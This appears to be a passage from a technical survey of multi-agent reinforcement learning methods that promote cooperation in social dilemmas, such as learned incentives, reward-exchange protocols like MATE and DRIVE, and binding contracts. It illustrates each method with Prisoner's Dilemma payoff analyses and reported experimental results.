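Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness (LOLA) is the standard example of opponent shaping, which means acting to steer how another agent's policy changes as it learns. A LOLA agent assumes that its opponent is about to take one policy-gradient step, Δθ_j, and adjusts its own policy to increase J_i(θ_i, θ_j + Δθ_j).

A LOLA agent can influence its opponent only through its own behaviour. In a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma this gives it no influence, because the opponent gains 1 by defecting whatever the LOLA agent does, so Δθ_j never changes. LOLA needs repeated rounds, in which an agent can respond to its opponent's last move, and there it reaches about the same joint reward as LIO. A LIO reward directly changes the recipient's gain from defecting and leaves the giver's own actions free for the task, so the door agent can reward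 another agent for pulling the lever and walk to the door in the same step.

The two methods also differ in timing. LOLA predicts the opponent's update before it happens, with an approximation that drops a term that is generally not zero. LIO measures the effect after the recipient has learned, and the corresponding term is exactly zero because the rewards an agent gives to others never train its own policy. LIO has these advantages only where the environment lets agents reward each other.

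### What the giver has to know

The basic version of LIO reads the recipients' policy parameters and differentiates through their actual updates. Agents owned by different companies are unlikely to have this access to each other. In the decentralised version, the giver fits a model to each recipient's behaviour after every episode, choosing the parameters that make the observed actions most likely. It then simulates the recipient's update on this model. This version solved both the two-player and three-player Escape Room, but learned more slowly.

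It still requires each recipient's observations, actions and individual rewards, and the knowledge that the recipient learns by policy gradient. Mohamed and colleagues' method could estimate the rewards where agents value the same things, although they tested it with social preferences and not with payments. The learning rule may be harder to reproduce. *Reciprocal Reward Influence Encourages Cooperation From Self-Interested Agents* points out that modern learners adjust the step size for every weight, replay old experience at random and add bonuses for exploration, all of which make another agent's updates hard to model.

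In *Incentive Design for Multi-Agent Systems*, Wei, Han and Fu (2026) study one leader that makes side payments to several followers. The leader maximises its own return minus a weighted payment cost. They assume that each follower finds its best policy given those payments, instead of taking a single learning step. This stronger assumption lets them prove a stronger guarantee, that their algorithm converges to a stationary point, where no small change in the payments improves the result. They also checked this in a gridworld.

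However, their followers never affect one another's rewards or surroundings, so there is no social dilemma among them. The method also assumes that a follower with two equally good options picks the one the leader prefers. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the method would therefore treat an incentive of exactly 1 as enough to secure cooperation, but that incentive would give a policy-gradient learner no gradient toward either action.

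### When several agents benefit

Suppose that cooperating lowers one agent's reward by 1 and raises the reward of each of its two neighbours by 2. Either neighbour would gain by paying the agent 1.1 to cooperate, but each would rather the other paid. This is a second-order social dilemma, a free-rider problem over who provides the incentives. *Birds of a Feather Flock Together* (Dong, Wang and colleagues, 2021) found that this dilemma makes learned incentives unstable, with groups swinging between cooperation and defection.

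They traced the cause in a one-step game with ten agents. Some contributors to a public good also paid 0.35 to impose a fine of 2 on each defector. Other contributors got the same benefits without paying for fines, so learning steadily replaced the punishers with contributors who didn't punish. Once the punishers were gone, defection spread again.

Dong and colleagues' remedy is homophily, the tendency of similar people to behave alike. Each agent learns one set of action values for its moves and another for rewarding, fining or ignoring each other agent. An added training term pushes agents that act alike in the environment to give similar incentives. If one apple picker rewards the cleaners, this term pushes the other pickers to reward them too.

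Dong and colleagues' method, which includes a homophily term, produced stable cooperation in Cleanup and Harvest within about 5 million steps, in five runs per setting. LIO learned Cleanup with three agents in 2 million steps but did worse in larger groups. In the five-agent game, three pickers ended up rewarding two cleaners. Without the homophily term, Dong and colleagues' method did worse than every baseline in Cleanup with five or ten agents. When they let received incentives count towards learning what to give, agents kept rewarding one another regardless of how they acted.

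Giving an incentive reduced the giver's own reward by only a tenth of the incentive's value. The designer also builds in the homophily term, since an agent trained purely on its own return would do better by letting the others provide the incentives.

### Sharing reward with those who helped

Kong, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Balance Altruism and Self-interest Based on Empathy in Mixed-Motive Games*, object that LIO's payments don't come out of the giver's own reward, which changes the game the agents are playing. Their alternative, LASE, uses zero-sum transfers. Agent i gives agent j a share of its reward that depends on how much j's latest action helped:

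$$w_{ij} = \frac{Q_i(o_i, a) - \sum_{a_j'} \hat\pi_j(a_j')\, Q_i(o_i, a_{-j}, a_j')}{(N-1)\,(\max_{a_j'} Q_i - \min_{a_j'} Q_i)}$$

Q_i is the return that agent i expects given everyone's actions. The sum is the return i would have expected before seeing j's action, with the other agents' actions unchanged. If Q_i is lower than the sum, j's share is zero. Agent i learns Q_i from its own rewards. It also learns to estimate what j can see and uses that to predict j's actions, so it doesn't need to know j's rewards. LASE doesn't model how the recipient learns. It rewards j for help already given, whether or not the reward will lead to more help.

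Because a gift is a share of the giver's reward, adding a constant to every payoff can change what the agents learn, even though it leaves the dilemma itself unchanged. Suppose two agents play a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma with s added to every payoff. Both cooperate with probability q, predict each other accurately and treat the current shares as fixed when they learn. A cooperator receives a share of 1 − q of the other agent's reward, and cooperating beats defecting by s(1 − q) − 1. With the original payoffs (s = 0), there is no positive reward to share, and both agents learn to defect. With s = 3, the probability of cooperation settles at two-thirds. It can't reach 100% because the gift shrinks as cooperation becomes expected.

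Kong and colleagues report about 93% cooperation in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, but their payoffs make cooperation easier than the payoffs used here. A defector gains 0.2 and reduces its partner's payoff by 1.2, a ratio of one to six, compared with one to two here.

Kong and colleagues also tested LASE in four sequential social dilemmas, with five runs each. It came close to the maximum of 120 in a snowdrift game, where clearing a drift subtracts 4 from one agent's reward and adds 6 to everyone's, and to the maximum of 20 in a version of the Stag Hunt. It did well in the Coin game and Cleanup, though not as well as agents trained on the group's total reward. LIO performed poorly in all four. They note that LIO's payment scale must be set by hand for each game, so part of the difference may come from tuning.

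In Cleanup, one of four LASE agents did all the cleaning and picked no apples, and the other three sent it the largest gifts. Equality was 0.802, compared with 0.496 for the agents trained on total reward. With one agent in four picking no apples, equality in apples alone couldn't exceed 0.75, so the 0.802 must include gifts as income.

LASE also offered some protection against free riders. It gave less reward to a scripted defector than to a scripted cleaner, and in a group with three ordinary learners, its gifts led one of them to clean.

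### Punishment that stops when it fails

Agents can use a similar estimate of who did harm to set fines. *Adaptive Punishment for Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games* (Tang, Kong and colleagues, 2026) has each agent first train a network to predict which actions by another agent would most reduce its own environment reward. An action counts as defection if the network gives it a higher probability than it would have if all actions were equally likely, and the fine grows with that probability. The agent observes the others' actions and its own reward.

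Each agent also checks whether its fines are working. It divides play into windows of time and counts how often another agent defects in each. The probability that it fines that agent is one minus the fraction of past windows in which fines failed to reduce defection. An opponent that never responds receives fewer and fewer fines, so the punisher loses less reward by issuing them.

Tang and colleagues compared the full method with two reduced versions. These are average collective environment rewards over five runs, with fines left out:

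| Version | Coin game | Snowdrift | Stag Hunt | Foraging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 24.6 | 119.6 | 19.0 | 439 |
| Untrained defection network | 0.0 | 31.8 | 0.0 | 61 |
| Constant chance of punishing | 24.6 | 119.5 | 19.0 | 439 |

In Foraging, some agents can take forbidden berries that permanently reduce the value of everyone else's. The trained network accounts for nearly all of the benefit. Adjusting the chance of punishing made almost no difference when all the agents used the method, because they soon stopped defecting, but it did matter against scripted opponents that defected regardless.

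A fixed rule decides whether these agents punish, so none of them can leave the punishing to others. Tang and colleagues also set the fine in each game to offset what a defector might gain. In the Coin game, for instance, the fine was 1.1, just above the value of a coin. The results show that well-aimed fines of the right size work, but not whether selfish agents would learn to impose them.

### Returning favours without a payment channel

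Many environments give agents no way to send one another rewards. *Reciprocal Reward Influence* introduces Reciprocators, which use ordinary actions to reward and punish. A Reciprocator estimates how much its own action and its partner's action each raised or lowered the other agent's expected return, compared with what the acting agent usually does. It keeps a running balance B, adding the partner's influence on its own return and subtracting its influence on the partner's return. At each step it receives an intrinsic reward equal to B times its current influence on the partner's return, so it is rewarded for raising that return when B is positive and for lowering it when B is negative.

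In the Prisoner's Dilemma, cooperating instead of defecting raises the partner's reward by 2. For the Reciprocator, this adds 2B to its intrinsic reward and lowers its extrinsic reward by 1, so if it looks one step ahead, it should cooperate when B exceeds one half. Suppose both players cooperate half the time, and the partner cooperates in a round where the Reciprocator defects. The partner's influence is +1 and the Reciprocator's is −1, so the balance B rises by 2, which is easily enough to make the Reciprocator cooperate in return.

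The method needs the full state, everyone's actions and everyone's rewards, but not the partner's learning rule. These are average rewards per round in the repeated game. M-FOS is a shaping method that practises beforehand on many complete training runs against its opponents:

| First agent | Second agent | First agent's reward | Second agent's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary learner | Ordinary learner | −1.98 | −1.98 |
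| Reciprocator | Ordinary learner | −1.03 | −1.06 |
| Reciprocator | LOLA | −1.05 | −1.08 |
| Reciprocator | M-FOS | −1.06 | −0.98 |
| M-FOS | Ordinary learner | −0.65 | −1.88 |

A Reciprocator brought an ordinary learner close to mutual cooperation and exploited it only a little, whereas M-FOS exploited the same kind of learner. Pairs of Reciprocators averaged about 8 points per 32 steps in the Coin game over eight runs, compared with about 2 reported for LOLA agents that had to model their opponents.

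Cooperation was less steady when agents learned from sampled play instead of exact gradients. As an ordinary learner came to cooperate reliably, its cooperation no longer counted as a favour, so the balance faded and the Reciprocator began to defect. The learner then defected in response, and the cycle started again. LASE's gifts shrink in the same way because both methods credit an agent only for doing better than expected.

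In *Advantage Alignment Algorithms*, Duque, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024) simplify methods that shape other agents' learning through actions. Their method makes agents more likely to take mutually beneficial actions when the interaction so far has gone well. They also prove that existing shaping methods do this implicitly.

In *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games*, Lee, Wang and colleagues (2026) learn the update rule itself. After each match, a network uses the agent's own record of play, including its opponent's visible actions, to change the agent's policy, without access to the opponent's rewards, parameters or learning rule. They train the network to maximize the agent's return over simulated lifetimes of 100 matches against copies of itself, ordinary learners and fixed strategies. Its objective therefore covers effects beyond the single learning step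 used in LIO. In a tournament of five games against established shaping methods, it had the highest average score, and it also came first when each method played itself.

In training matches between the agent and copies of itself, which made up 40% of the initial mix, Lee and colleagues gave both players a prosocial reward, the average of their two returns. The agent's cooperation with its copies therefore doesn't come from self-interest alone.

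An agent can also shape another through its actions purely for its own gain. In *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (2025), a language-model agent trained to shape its opponent in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma earned an average reward of 3.96 per round. The opponent averaged 0.1, less than it would have earned if both had always defected.

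## Fixed protocols for exchanging rewards

Learning how to reward another agent takes time and usually requires a model of that agent. A designer can avoid both by fixing in advance when agents send a reward, how much they send and how the recipient should reply. The agents then learn only how to act in the environment.

The main argument for a fixed rule is that it can build in reciprocity. Phan, Sommer and colleagues point out in *Emergent Cooperation from Mutual Acknowledgment Exchange in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* that gifting and LIO send rewards in one direction only, so the recipient cannot reply or object. A familiar remedy in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma is tit-for-tat, which starts by cooperating and then copies the partner's last move. But the agent must see that move and know whether it counts as defecting, which is hard in a game like Harvest. A protocol can instead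 respond to the agent's own rewards and to short messages from nearby agents.

### Evaluations from peers

An early version of this idea lets agents tell one another how well things are going. In the method of Hostallero, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Inducing Cooperation through Reward Reshaping based on Peer Evaluations*, agent k compares each step with what it expected:

$$z_k = r_k + \gamma \max_u Q_k(o_k', u) - Q_k(o_k, u_k)$$

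Here Q_k(o, u) is the return k expects from taking action u after observation o. The evaluation z is positive if the step went better than expected and negative if it went worse. Agent k sends z to its peers, normally the agents it can observe. Each peer averages the evaluations that follow its actions, multiplies the average by a weight w and adds the result to its environment reward.

In a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma, k's evaluation is 2 higher when its partner cooperates than when its partner defects, whatever k does or expects. Cooperating lowers the partner's own reward by 1, so the evaluations make it worthwhile once w exceeds one half, the same threshold as for a prosocial reward. Hostallero and colleagues used other payoffs, in which a defector gains 1 and its partner loses 3. During training, defecting went from 1 better than cooperating to 2 worse, as expected with a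 weight of 1.

The two approaches differ more in longer games. Hostallero and colleagues placed eight agents in a ring, where each wanted a certain number of gems and every transfer penalized both sides by 1. Independent learners stopped letting gems through once they had enough. Agents that shared their immediate rewards got worse after the first quarter of training, because sharing magnified the transfer penalties. Agents that exchanged evaluations, which also include expected future reward, did best.

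Each agent in this method has two networks. One learns from the environment reward alone and produces the evaluations, while the other learns from the total reward and chooses actions. When Hostallero and colleagues tried a single network, the evaluations an agent received also affected those it sent, so a poor evaluation early in training could spread through the group.

Hostallero and colleagues designed the method for agents with separate goals and some willingness to cooperate. The weight w represents that willingness, and an agent with w = 0 is an ordinary selfish learner. Sending an evaluation does not reduce the sender's reward, and an agent responds to evaluations only because its designer added them to its reward.

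### Tokens with a reply

Phan and colleagues' protocol, Mutual Acknowledgment Token Exchange (MATE), replaces the evaluation with a token of fixed value x. At every step, the agents do the following:

1. **Request.** Agent i checks whether r_i + γV_i(next) − V_i(now) is at least zero, where V_i is the return it expects from that point on. If so, its situation is at least as good as expected, and it sends a token worth x to every neighbour.
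2. **Response.** An agent that receives a token repeats the check with x added to its own reward. It replies with +x if it passes and −x if it still fails.
3. **Reward.** Each agent adds to its environment reward one token if it received any requests, plus the lowest reply to its own request.

An agent can gain at most 2x or lose at most x in a step, however many neighbours it has. A single negative reply outweighs any number of positive ones. Phan and colleagues chose this rule because, if agents added up the replies, positive replies from a satisfied majority could outweigh the negative reply from the one agent that was doing badly.

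Suppose that in the Prisoner's Dilemma two cooperators thank each other and accept, while two defectors send nothing. A lone defector sends a token, but the cooperator it exploited is still worse off than expected and rejects it. The row player's total reward is then:

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | −1 + 2x | −3 + x |
| **Defect** | −x | −2 |

Cooperating with a cooperator is better than defecting when −1 + 2x exceeds −x, so the token value x must be above ⅓. Cooperating with a defector is at least as good as defecting when −3 + x is at least −2, so x must be at least 1. At x = 1, the value Phan and colleagues used, cooperating earns 2 more than defecting if the partner cooperates and the same if the partner defects. The policy gradient therefore points towards cooperation unless the partner always defects.

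The token's value also has an upper limit. A lone cooperator that expected −1 and received −3 falls 2 short. A token of 2 or more covers that shortfall, so the cooperator accepts the token and rewards the agent that exploited it.

The table also assumes that defectors fail the check. The check compares rewards with expectations, so two agents that have come to expect −2 may pass it and exchange tokens for defecting. The payoff analysis doesn't rule this out, which makes the experiments more important than the table.

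### MATE in the test games

Phan and colleagues ran each method 20 times. In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, MATE was among the most cooperative methods, as were LIO and LOLA, based on their published results. Ordinary learners and gifting agents ended in mutual defection. A version of MATE that compared each reward with the agent's average past reward, ignoring expected future reward, also ended in mutual defection.

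In the Coin game with two and four players, MATE had the highest collective return and the highest share of coins collected by the player of the matching colour. In the two-player game, one LIO agent seems to have collected most of the coins while rewarding the other for moving elsewhere. In Harvest, no method stood out with six agents. With twelve agents, the other methods improved and then declined as agents tagged one another more often, while MATE kept its high return and sustainability.

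These results depended on token size. In the four-player Coin game, collective return fell below that of random movement at every tested value except 1. With larger tokens, a single agent often used them to get the others to stay away and took the coins itself. In Harvest, any token value from 0.5 to 2 worked well. At 4, agents that could see one another earned more by standing idle and exchanging tokens than by picking apples, so mainly isolated agents picked them.

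Agents in MATE don't give up any of their own reward to send a token, so the tokens add to the total reward. Two cooperators with x = 1 have a combined reward of 2, although the environment gave them −2. Phan and colleagues acknowledge that this changes the game, but MATE limits the extra reward to 2x per agent per step by taking only the maximum request and minimum reply.

### Setting the token automatically

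In *MEDIATE*, Altmann, Winter and colleagues (2024) tested how the right token value depends on the game. A token of 1 worked in the Coin game with two, four and six players but failed when they divided all the rewards by ten. With more players, the range of suitable values narrowed. When they let two players use different tokens, pairs using 1 and 1 or 2 and 2 cooperated most. A pair using 1 and 2 cooperated less because the agent with the larger token had more influence over the other.

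In MEDIATE, each agent starts with a token of 0.1 and adjusts it after every epoch, which is a batch of ten episodes:

$$\Delta x_i = 0.1 \cdot \frac{V_i^{\text{now}} - V_i^{\text{before}}}{V_i^{\text{before}}} \cdot |r_i^{\min}|$$

V_i is the agent's typical estimate of its return during the epoch, and r_i^min is the lowest environment reward it has ever received. If V_i falls from −20 to −22 in the Prisoner's Dilemma, where the lowest reward is −3, the token grows by 0.1 · 0.1 · 3 = 0.03. The token can't fall below zero.

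The agents then agree on the average of their tokens without revealing their own. Each agent splits its token into random parts that add up to the token, keeps one and sends the others to its neighbours. Every agent adds up the parts it holds and shares only that sum. These sums add up to the total of all the tokens, so dividing by the number of agents gives the average. In Harvest, where agents can't all see one another, they pass the sums along over several steps.

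There are two versions. In the synchronised version, an agent replaces its own token with the average before the next adjustment. In the isolated version, it keeps adjusting its own token separately. The table gives average final results over eight runs:

| Method | Coin, two players, rewards divided by ten: share of own coins | Coin, six players: share of own coins | Harvest: collective return |
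|---|---|---|---|
| MEDIATE, synchronised | 0.93 | 0.50 | 1,212 |
| MEDIATE, isolated | 0.97 | 0.41 | 1,232 |
| Automatic tokens, no averaging | 0.86 | 0.18 | 1,204 |
| MATE, token of 1 | 0.69 | 0.39 | 1,177 |
| LIO | 0.69 | 0.17 | 1,192 |
| Ordinary learners | 0.50 | 0.16 | 1,220 |

The ordinary learners' shares are about what players would get by ignoring colour, one half with two players and one sixth with six. With six players, agents with automatic tokens did hardly better than that until they agreed on a common value. The results are much less favourable in Harvest, where MATE collected less than ordinary learners and MEDIATE beat them by at most 12 apples' worth of reward in about 1,200.

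The update rule also has little connection to the conditions for cooperation. Adding 3 to every payoff in the Prisoner's Dilemma leaves the required token at 1 but raises the lowest reward to 0. Once an agent has received a reward of 0, the formula never changes its token again, so the token stays too small.

### Exchanging differences in reward

Altmann and colleagues introduced a protocol in January 2026 that has no token to set. It is called Dynamic Reward Incentives for Variable Exchange (DRIVE), and it uses the differences between the agents' own rewards as incentives. A journal version, *Dynamic Reward Incentives for Emergent Cooperation under Changing Rewards* (Altmann, Zorn and colleagues, 2026), followed in August. At each step:

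1. Every agent updates r̄, its average environment reward so far in the current epoch.
2. An agent that passes MATE's first check, meaning that it did at least as well as expected, sends its latest reward to its neighbours as a request.
3. Each neighbour j subtracts that reward from its own average and sends back the difference, r̄_j − r_i.
4. Both sides use the differences to adjust their rewards:

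$$r_i^{\text{DRIVE}} = r_i - \min_j(\bar r_i - r_j) + \min_j(\bar r_j - r_i)$$

The first minimum is over the requests that i received, and the second is over the replies to i's own request. Either term is zero if there were no messages of its kind.

Suppose one player in the Prisoner's Dilemma repeatedly exploits the other. The defector receives 0 and sends it as a request. The cooperator's average is −3, so it replies with −3 − 0 = −3. The defector's total reward becomes 0 − 3 = −3, and the cooperator's becomes −3 − (−3) = 0. The two have swapped payoffs. When both cooperate or both defect, the differences are zero in the long run, so the row player's total reward is:

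| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | −1 | 0 |
| **Defect** | −3 | −2 |

Cooperating now earns 2 more than defecting whatever the other player does, so neither greed nor fear is a reason to defect. Altmann and colleagues prove that the rule removes both reasons in every Prisoner's Dilemma, assuming the averages have settled. They extend the result to larger groups in which each agent plays a separate Prisoner's Dilemma with each neighbour and applies the rule to each pair.

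The full swap happens only after sustained exploitation. If a player defects once after sustained mutual cooperation, its partner's average is still about −1, so the defector ends up with −1, the same as if it had cooperated. Altmann and colleagues chose the average so that one unlucky step would not trigger a large penalty, but this also means that an occasional defection carries almost no penalty.

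In a larger group, the second minimum depends only on the worst-off neighbour. Suppose a defector has ten neighbours, one of whom loses 2 while the rest are unaffected. Under Hostallero and colleagues' method with w = 1, the average evaluation would be −0.2, too small to offset a gain of 1. DRIVE uses the largest complaint in full, so adding neighbours with no complaint doesn't weaken it.

The drawback of this protection is that an agent's own reward drops out of its training signal when it sends a request. Agent i's reward r_i is added once and subtracted once, which leaves only its worst-off neighbour's average, plus any adjustment for requests it received. An agent that picks an apple beside a poor neighbour therefore trains mainly on the neighbour's low average, even if that neighbour is poor because it is bad at finding apples.

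### Why changes in reward cancel out

Suppose every environment reward r becomes cr + b, with c above zero and the same c and b for all agents. A difference between two rewards then becomes

$$(c\,\bar r_j + b) - (c\,r_i + b) = c\,(\bar r_j - r_i)$$

The shift b disappears, and the scale c multiplies the incentives by the same factor as the environment rewards. For example, doubling every payoff in the Prisoner's Dilemma and adding 3 gives a lone defector 3 and a lone cooperator −3. The cooperator's payoff minus the defector's is now −6 instead of −3, and the two still swap payoffs. After the swap, cooperating is better than defecting by 4 instead of 2.

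A fixed token doesn't adjust in this way. After the payoffs double, MATE needs a token of 2. With a token of 1, cooperating is better by 1 against a cooperator but worse by 1 against a defector, so the game becomes a Stag Hunt. Once the payoffs more than triple, defecting is better in both cases. Rescaling each agent's returns to a standard size before learning, a common practice, doesn't solve the problem because, as Altmann and colleagues explain, it leaves the ratio between the incentives and the environment rewards unchanged. A change of scale doesn't affect ordinary learners with rescaled returns, but they still learn to defect.

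The invariance proof leaves out the check that determines whether an agent sends a request. That check relies on learned expectations. If payoffs suddenly double, two cooperators that each expected −1 instead receive −2 each, fail the check and stop sending requests until their expectations adjust.

Assuming that the change is the same for everyone is more restrictive, because a worn sensor, for example, may affect only one agent. Suppose one player's sensor adds 3 to every reward it reads. If both players cooperate and keep sending requests, that player's total reward is −4. If it steadily exploits its partner, its total is −3, so defecting is better again even though both players follow the protocol honestly. Any constant error above 2 has this effect.

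### DRIVE when rewards change

Altmann and colleagues compared DRIVE with MATE, LIO, inequity aversion and ordinary policy-gradient learning in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, the Coin game with two and four players, and Harvest with twelve. They ran each method 20 times for 4,000 epochs. They measured cooperation by behaviour, such as how often both players cooperated or what share of coins went to the matching player, because changing the rewards would distort the scores.

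With stable rewards, DRIVE had no clear advantage over MATE. They performed equally well in the two-player Coin game, where both beat all the other methods. DRIVE was slightly more cooperative with four players, and MATE was slightly more sustainable in Harvest.

The researchers then repeated the experiments with four kinds of change:

| Change | Factor applied to the rewards | Intended to represent |
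|---|---|---|
| Linear increase | Rises from 1 to 5 | Growing demand |
| Exponential decay | Falls from 1 to about 0.02 | Sensor wear |
| Stepwise increase | Starts at 10 and rises by 1 every 1,000 epochs | A move from simulation to reality |
| Damped wave | Swings between 0 and a shrinking maximum | Irregular human feedback |

DRIVE's results hardly changed under the first three. Under the damped wave, cooperation dipped when the rewards came close to zero, leaving almost no dilemma to solve, and then recovered. MATE withstood only the linear increase in Harvest. In the other cases it became much less cooperative, sometimes less so than ordinary learners. However, MATE agents in Harvest tagged one another out of play less than DRIVE agents did under every change except the stepwise increase.

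The minimum token in the Prisoner's Dilemma grows with the rewards, so a token of 1 was far too small when the rewards increased stepwise, where MATE needed a token of at least 10. When the rewards decayed exponentially, a token of 1 became too large. By the end, an exploited cooperator lost about 0.04, and the token more than made up for that loss, so the cooperator would accept it and reward the defector.

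LIO coped with all four changes in the four-player Coin game but did worse in the other games. Under the stepwise increase in the Prisoner's Dilemma, the recipient gave up at least 10 in reward by cooperating. LIO's incentives were capped at 3, so it could not have offered enough however well it learned. This is a weakness of fixed limits, although a designer who expected such a change could have raised the cap.

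The results are less informative about inequity aversion. Altmann and colleagues set the penalty for being ahead at 0.05, well below the ⅓ needed to remove greed in this Prisoner's Dilemma, so the method was bound to fail even before the rewards changed. Its penalties are based on differences in reward, so adding the same amount to all rewards leaves them unchanged, and scaling all rewards scales them by the same factor, as in DRIVE. With suitable weights, inequity aversion might have coped with the changes too.

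The experiments also did not test MEDIATE, which adjusts its tokens to the rewards, or a simple prosocial reward. DRIVE agents already send each other their rewards, so each could add the others' rewards to its own. With any fixed w above ½, this would also make cooperation the better choice in this game at every scale. The experiments therefore show that DRIVE handles changes that make fixed tokens and caps fail, but they do not show that it needs such an elaborate exchange to do so.

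### Who agrees to run the protocol

Under these protocols, agents train on adjusted rewards that favour cooperation. A critic could object that this assumes the cooperation it is supposed to produce, because a selfish agent has no reason to accept the adjustment. In DRIVE, for example, a defector triggers its own penalty by sending a request. Altmann and colleagues reply that changing payoffs to make cooperation individually rational is standard reward design. That is a good answer when one organisation builds all the agents, but that organisation could also give them a social preference.

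Even then, a protocol can be more practical because agents need to communicate only with their neighbours. MATE's tokens also don't directly reveal what an agent is trying to achieve, which could matter if different companies' agents share a network. DRIVE gives up some of this privacy because each request contains the sender's actual reward.

When the agents have different owners, each owner presumably cares about the environment reward, not the adjusted reward used for training. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each owner gets −1 if both agents run DRIVE and −2 if neither does, so both owners would benefit from agreeing to use it. If one agent refuses to exchange any messages, the other agent's reward is no longer adjusted either, and that agent learns to defect, so refusing outright gains nothing.

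An owner could do better by having its agent send requests but ignore the replies when it trains. The partner would still receive its adjustment and keep cooperating, while the defector would collect 0 and leave the partner's owner with −3. The owners' choice of whether to run the protocol honestly therefore has the same payoffs as the agents' original Prisoner's Dilemma. Owners have options that a learning algorithm lacks, such as inspecting each other's software or signing an enforceable agreement, but the protocol provides neither.

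## Contracts, reward shares and outside planners

An owner can cheat on a protocol such as DRIVE by training its agent on the unadjusted reward. A binding contract prevents this. The agents agree on reward transfers before they play, and the environment or another enforcer then carries them out automatically. Because an agent can't stop the transfers once it has agreed to them, contracts also address a weakness of gifting, where the giver's own learning makes its gifts rarer before the recipient has responded.

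### Formal contracts

*Get It in Writing* (Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell, 2022) adds two stages before the game, in which one agent proposes a contract and then every agent accepts or rejects it. The contract sets how much reward moves between the agents in each state for each combination of actions. These transfers add up to zero, and the contract can include a one-off payment on signing. If anyone rejects the contract, the agents play the original game. If they all accept, each trains on its environment reward plus or minus the transfers. The contract changes the agents' rewards but not which actions they can take.

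Suppose that in the Prisoner's Dilemma a defector must pay 1.5 to the other player. If both defect, the payments cancel. The row player's total reward is then:

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | −1 | −1.5 |
| **Defect** | −1.5 | −2 |

Cooperating is better by 0.5 in both columns, and any fine above 1 is enough to make it the better choice. Both players should sign, since they get −1 each with the contract and −2 each without it. Unlike a one-way payment for cooperating, the fine has no upper limit, because nobody pays it once both cooperate.

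Earlier contracts in this field bound agents to particular actions. Christoffersen and colleagues point out that no agent would agree to such a contract to clean the river in Cleanup, because cleaning brings it no reward. An agent might agree to a contract that rewards it for cleaning.

### When contracts lead to the best outcome

Christoffersen and colleagues prove that, with a wide enough choice of contracts, every subgame-perfect equilibrium maximises the agents' combined return. In such an equilibrium, no agent could gain by changing its policy from any point in the game, including points that play never reaches. This rules out empty threats, such as a threat not to clean under a contract that makes cleaning worthwhile.

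The proof depends on the proposer's self-interest. The other agents will not accept less than they would get without a contract, so the proposer can get at most the highest possible combined return minus those amounts. A contract with heavy enough penalties and the right signing fee gives the proposer this maximum. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the proposer can charge a signing fee of 1 in addition to the fine. The other player then gets −1 − 1 = −2, the same as without a contract, and the proposer gets −1 + 1 = 0.

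The proposer therefore takes the whole gain. In the Escape Room with fixed roles, for example, whichever agent proposes can keep almost all of the joint gain of 9. A designer can prevent this by limiting the transfers, but may lose some of the combined return.

The result needs several assumptions:

- **Observation.** The agents see the full state, and the contract can depend on everyone's actions. It can do without the actions if the next state always reveals who deviated.
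- **Size of transfers.** The contract can move as much reward as an agent could ever earn in the game.
- **One proposer.** If two or more agents can make proposals, some equilibria are inefficient, because an agent can use its own contract to improve its position before the next proposal.
- **Enforcement.** The transfers happen automatically.

The claim about every equilibrium also assumes that agents accept any contract that would benefit them. Acceptance must be unanimous, so an agent that expects someone else to refuse loses nothing by refusing too. Tewolde and colleagues note that in a version of contracting where agents vote on proposals, rejecting the contract and defecting remains a subgame-perfect equilibrium.

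### Training agents to propose and accept

Christoffersen and colleagues tested contracts with two, four and eight agents in five games, with five runs each. In each game, they decided what the contract would pay for, and the proposer chose only the amount:

| Game | What triggers the transfer | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma, n players | Defecting | 0 to n |
| Public goods | Each unit an agent doesn't invest | 0 to 1.2 |
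| Harvest | Eating an apple with fewer than four others nearby | 0 to 10 |
| Cleanup | Removing a piece of waste (the others pay) | 0 to 0.2 |
| Emergency Merge | A car's distance behind an ambulance as it passes (the ambulance pays) | 0 to 100 |

In Emergency Merge, each step of delay reduces the ambulance's reward by 100 and a car's by 1. The cars have no reason to let the ambulance through unless it compensates them.

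In complex games, a proposer trained with ordinary learning may settle on a bad contract, because a good one can look worthless before the agents have learned how to act under it. Multi-Objective Contract Augmentation Learning (MOCA) addresses this by splitting training into two stages. For the first nine-tenths of training, the agents play under randomly drawn contracts and learn what each is worth to them. MOCA then freezes their play and trains only the proposals and the decisions to accept them.

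Ordinary learning with contracts reached the best joint outcome in the Prisoner's Dilemma at every group size, but it fell behind in Cleanup with four and eight agents. MOCA had a higher collective return than selfish training and gifting in almost every case. In Harvest, Cleanup and Emergency Merge, it also matched or beat a central controller that chose everyone's actions. The exception was Harvest with two agents, who had so much room that they barely faced a dilemma. The controller often learned poorly, and its number of possible joint actions grows exponentially with group size, so beating it doesn't mean that the contracts were optimal.

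In the experiments, selfish agents learned to set the size of a reward transfer and agree to it, but the designers chose which behaviour would trigger it. The results therefore don't show that agents can make that choice themselves. The choice matters because a Harvest contract that penalised eating any apple, for example, would also discourage harmless picking.

### Committing a share of one's reward

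Agents can avoid listing actions altogether by agreeing to share their rewards. Willis, Du and colleagues (2023), in *Resolving social dilemmas with minimal reward transfer*, study agreements in which each agent commits, before play, to pass on a fixed share of everything it earns. If each of two agents passes on a share s, agent i's total reward is

$$(1-s)\,r_i + s\,r_j$$

This expression is the same as Peysakhovich and Lerer's prosocial reward, but here reward is actually transferred between agents, and a selfish partner that rejects the contract receives none of it.

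As with the prosocial reward, cooperating is the better choice in the Prisoner's Dilemma once s exceeds one third. At exactly one third, the row player's total reward is:

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | −1 | −2 |
| **Defect** | −1 | −2 |

Cooperating is now never worse than defecting, though a policy-gradient learner needs a slightly larger share to push it towards cooperation. With a share of one half, the table is the same as for the contract with a fine of 1.5.

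A share has two practical advantages over a fine. The enforcer needs to know only what each agent earned, not what it did. A share also scales with the rewards. If all the payoffs double, an agent gains 2 by defecting and a fine of 1.5 no longer deters it, but the threshold for sharing is still one third.

### The smallest share that works

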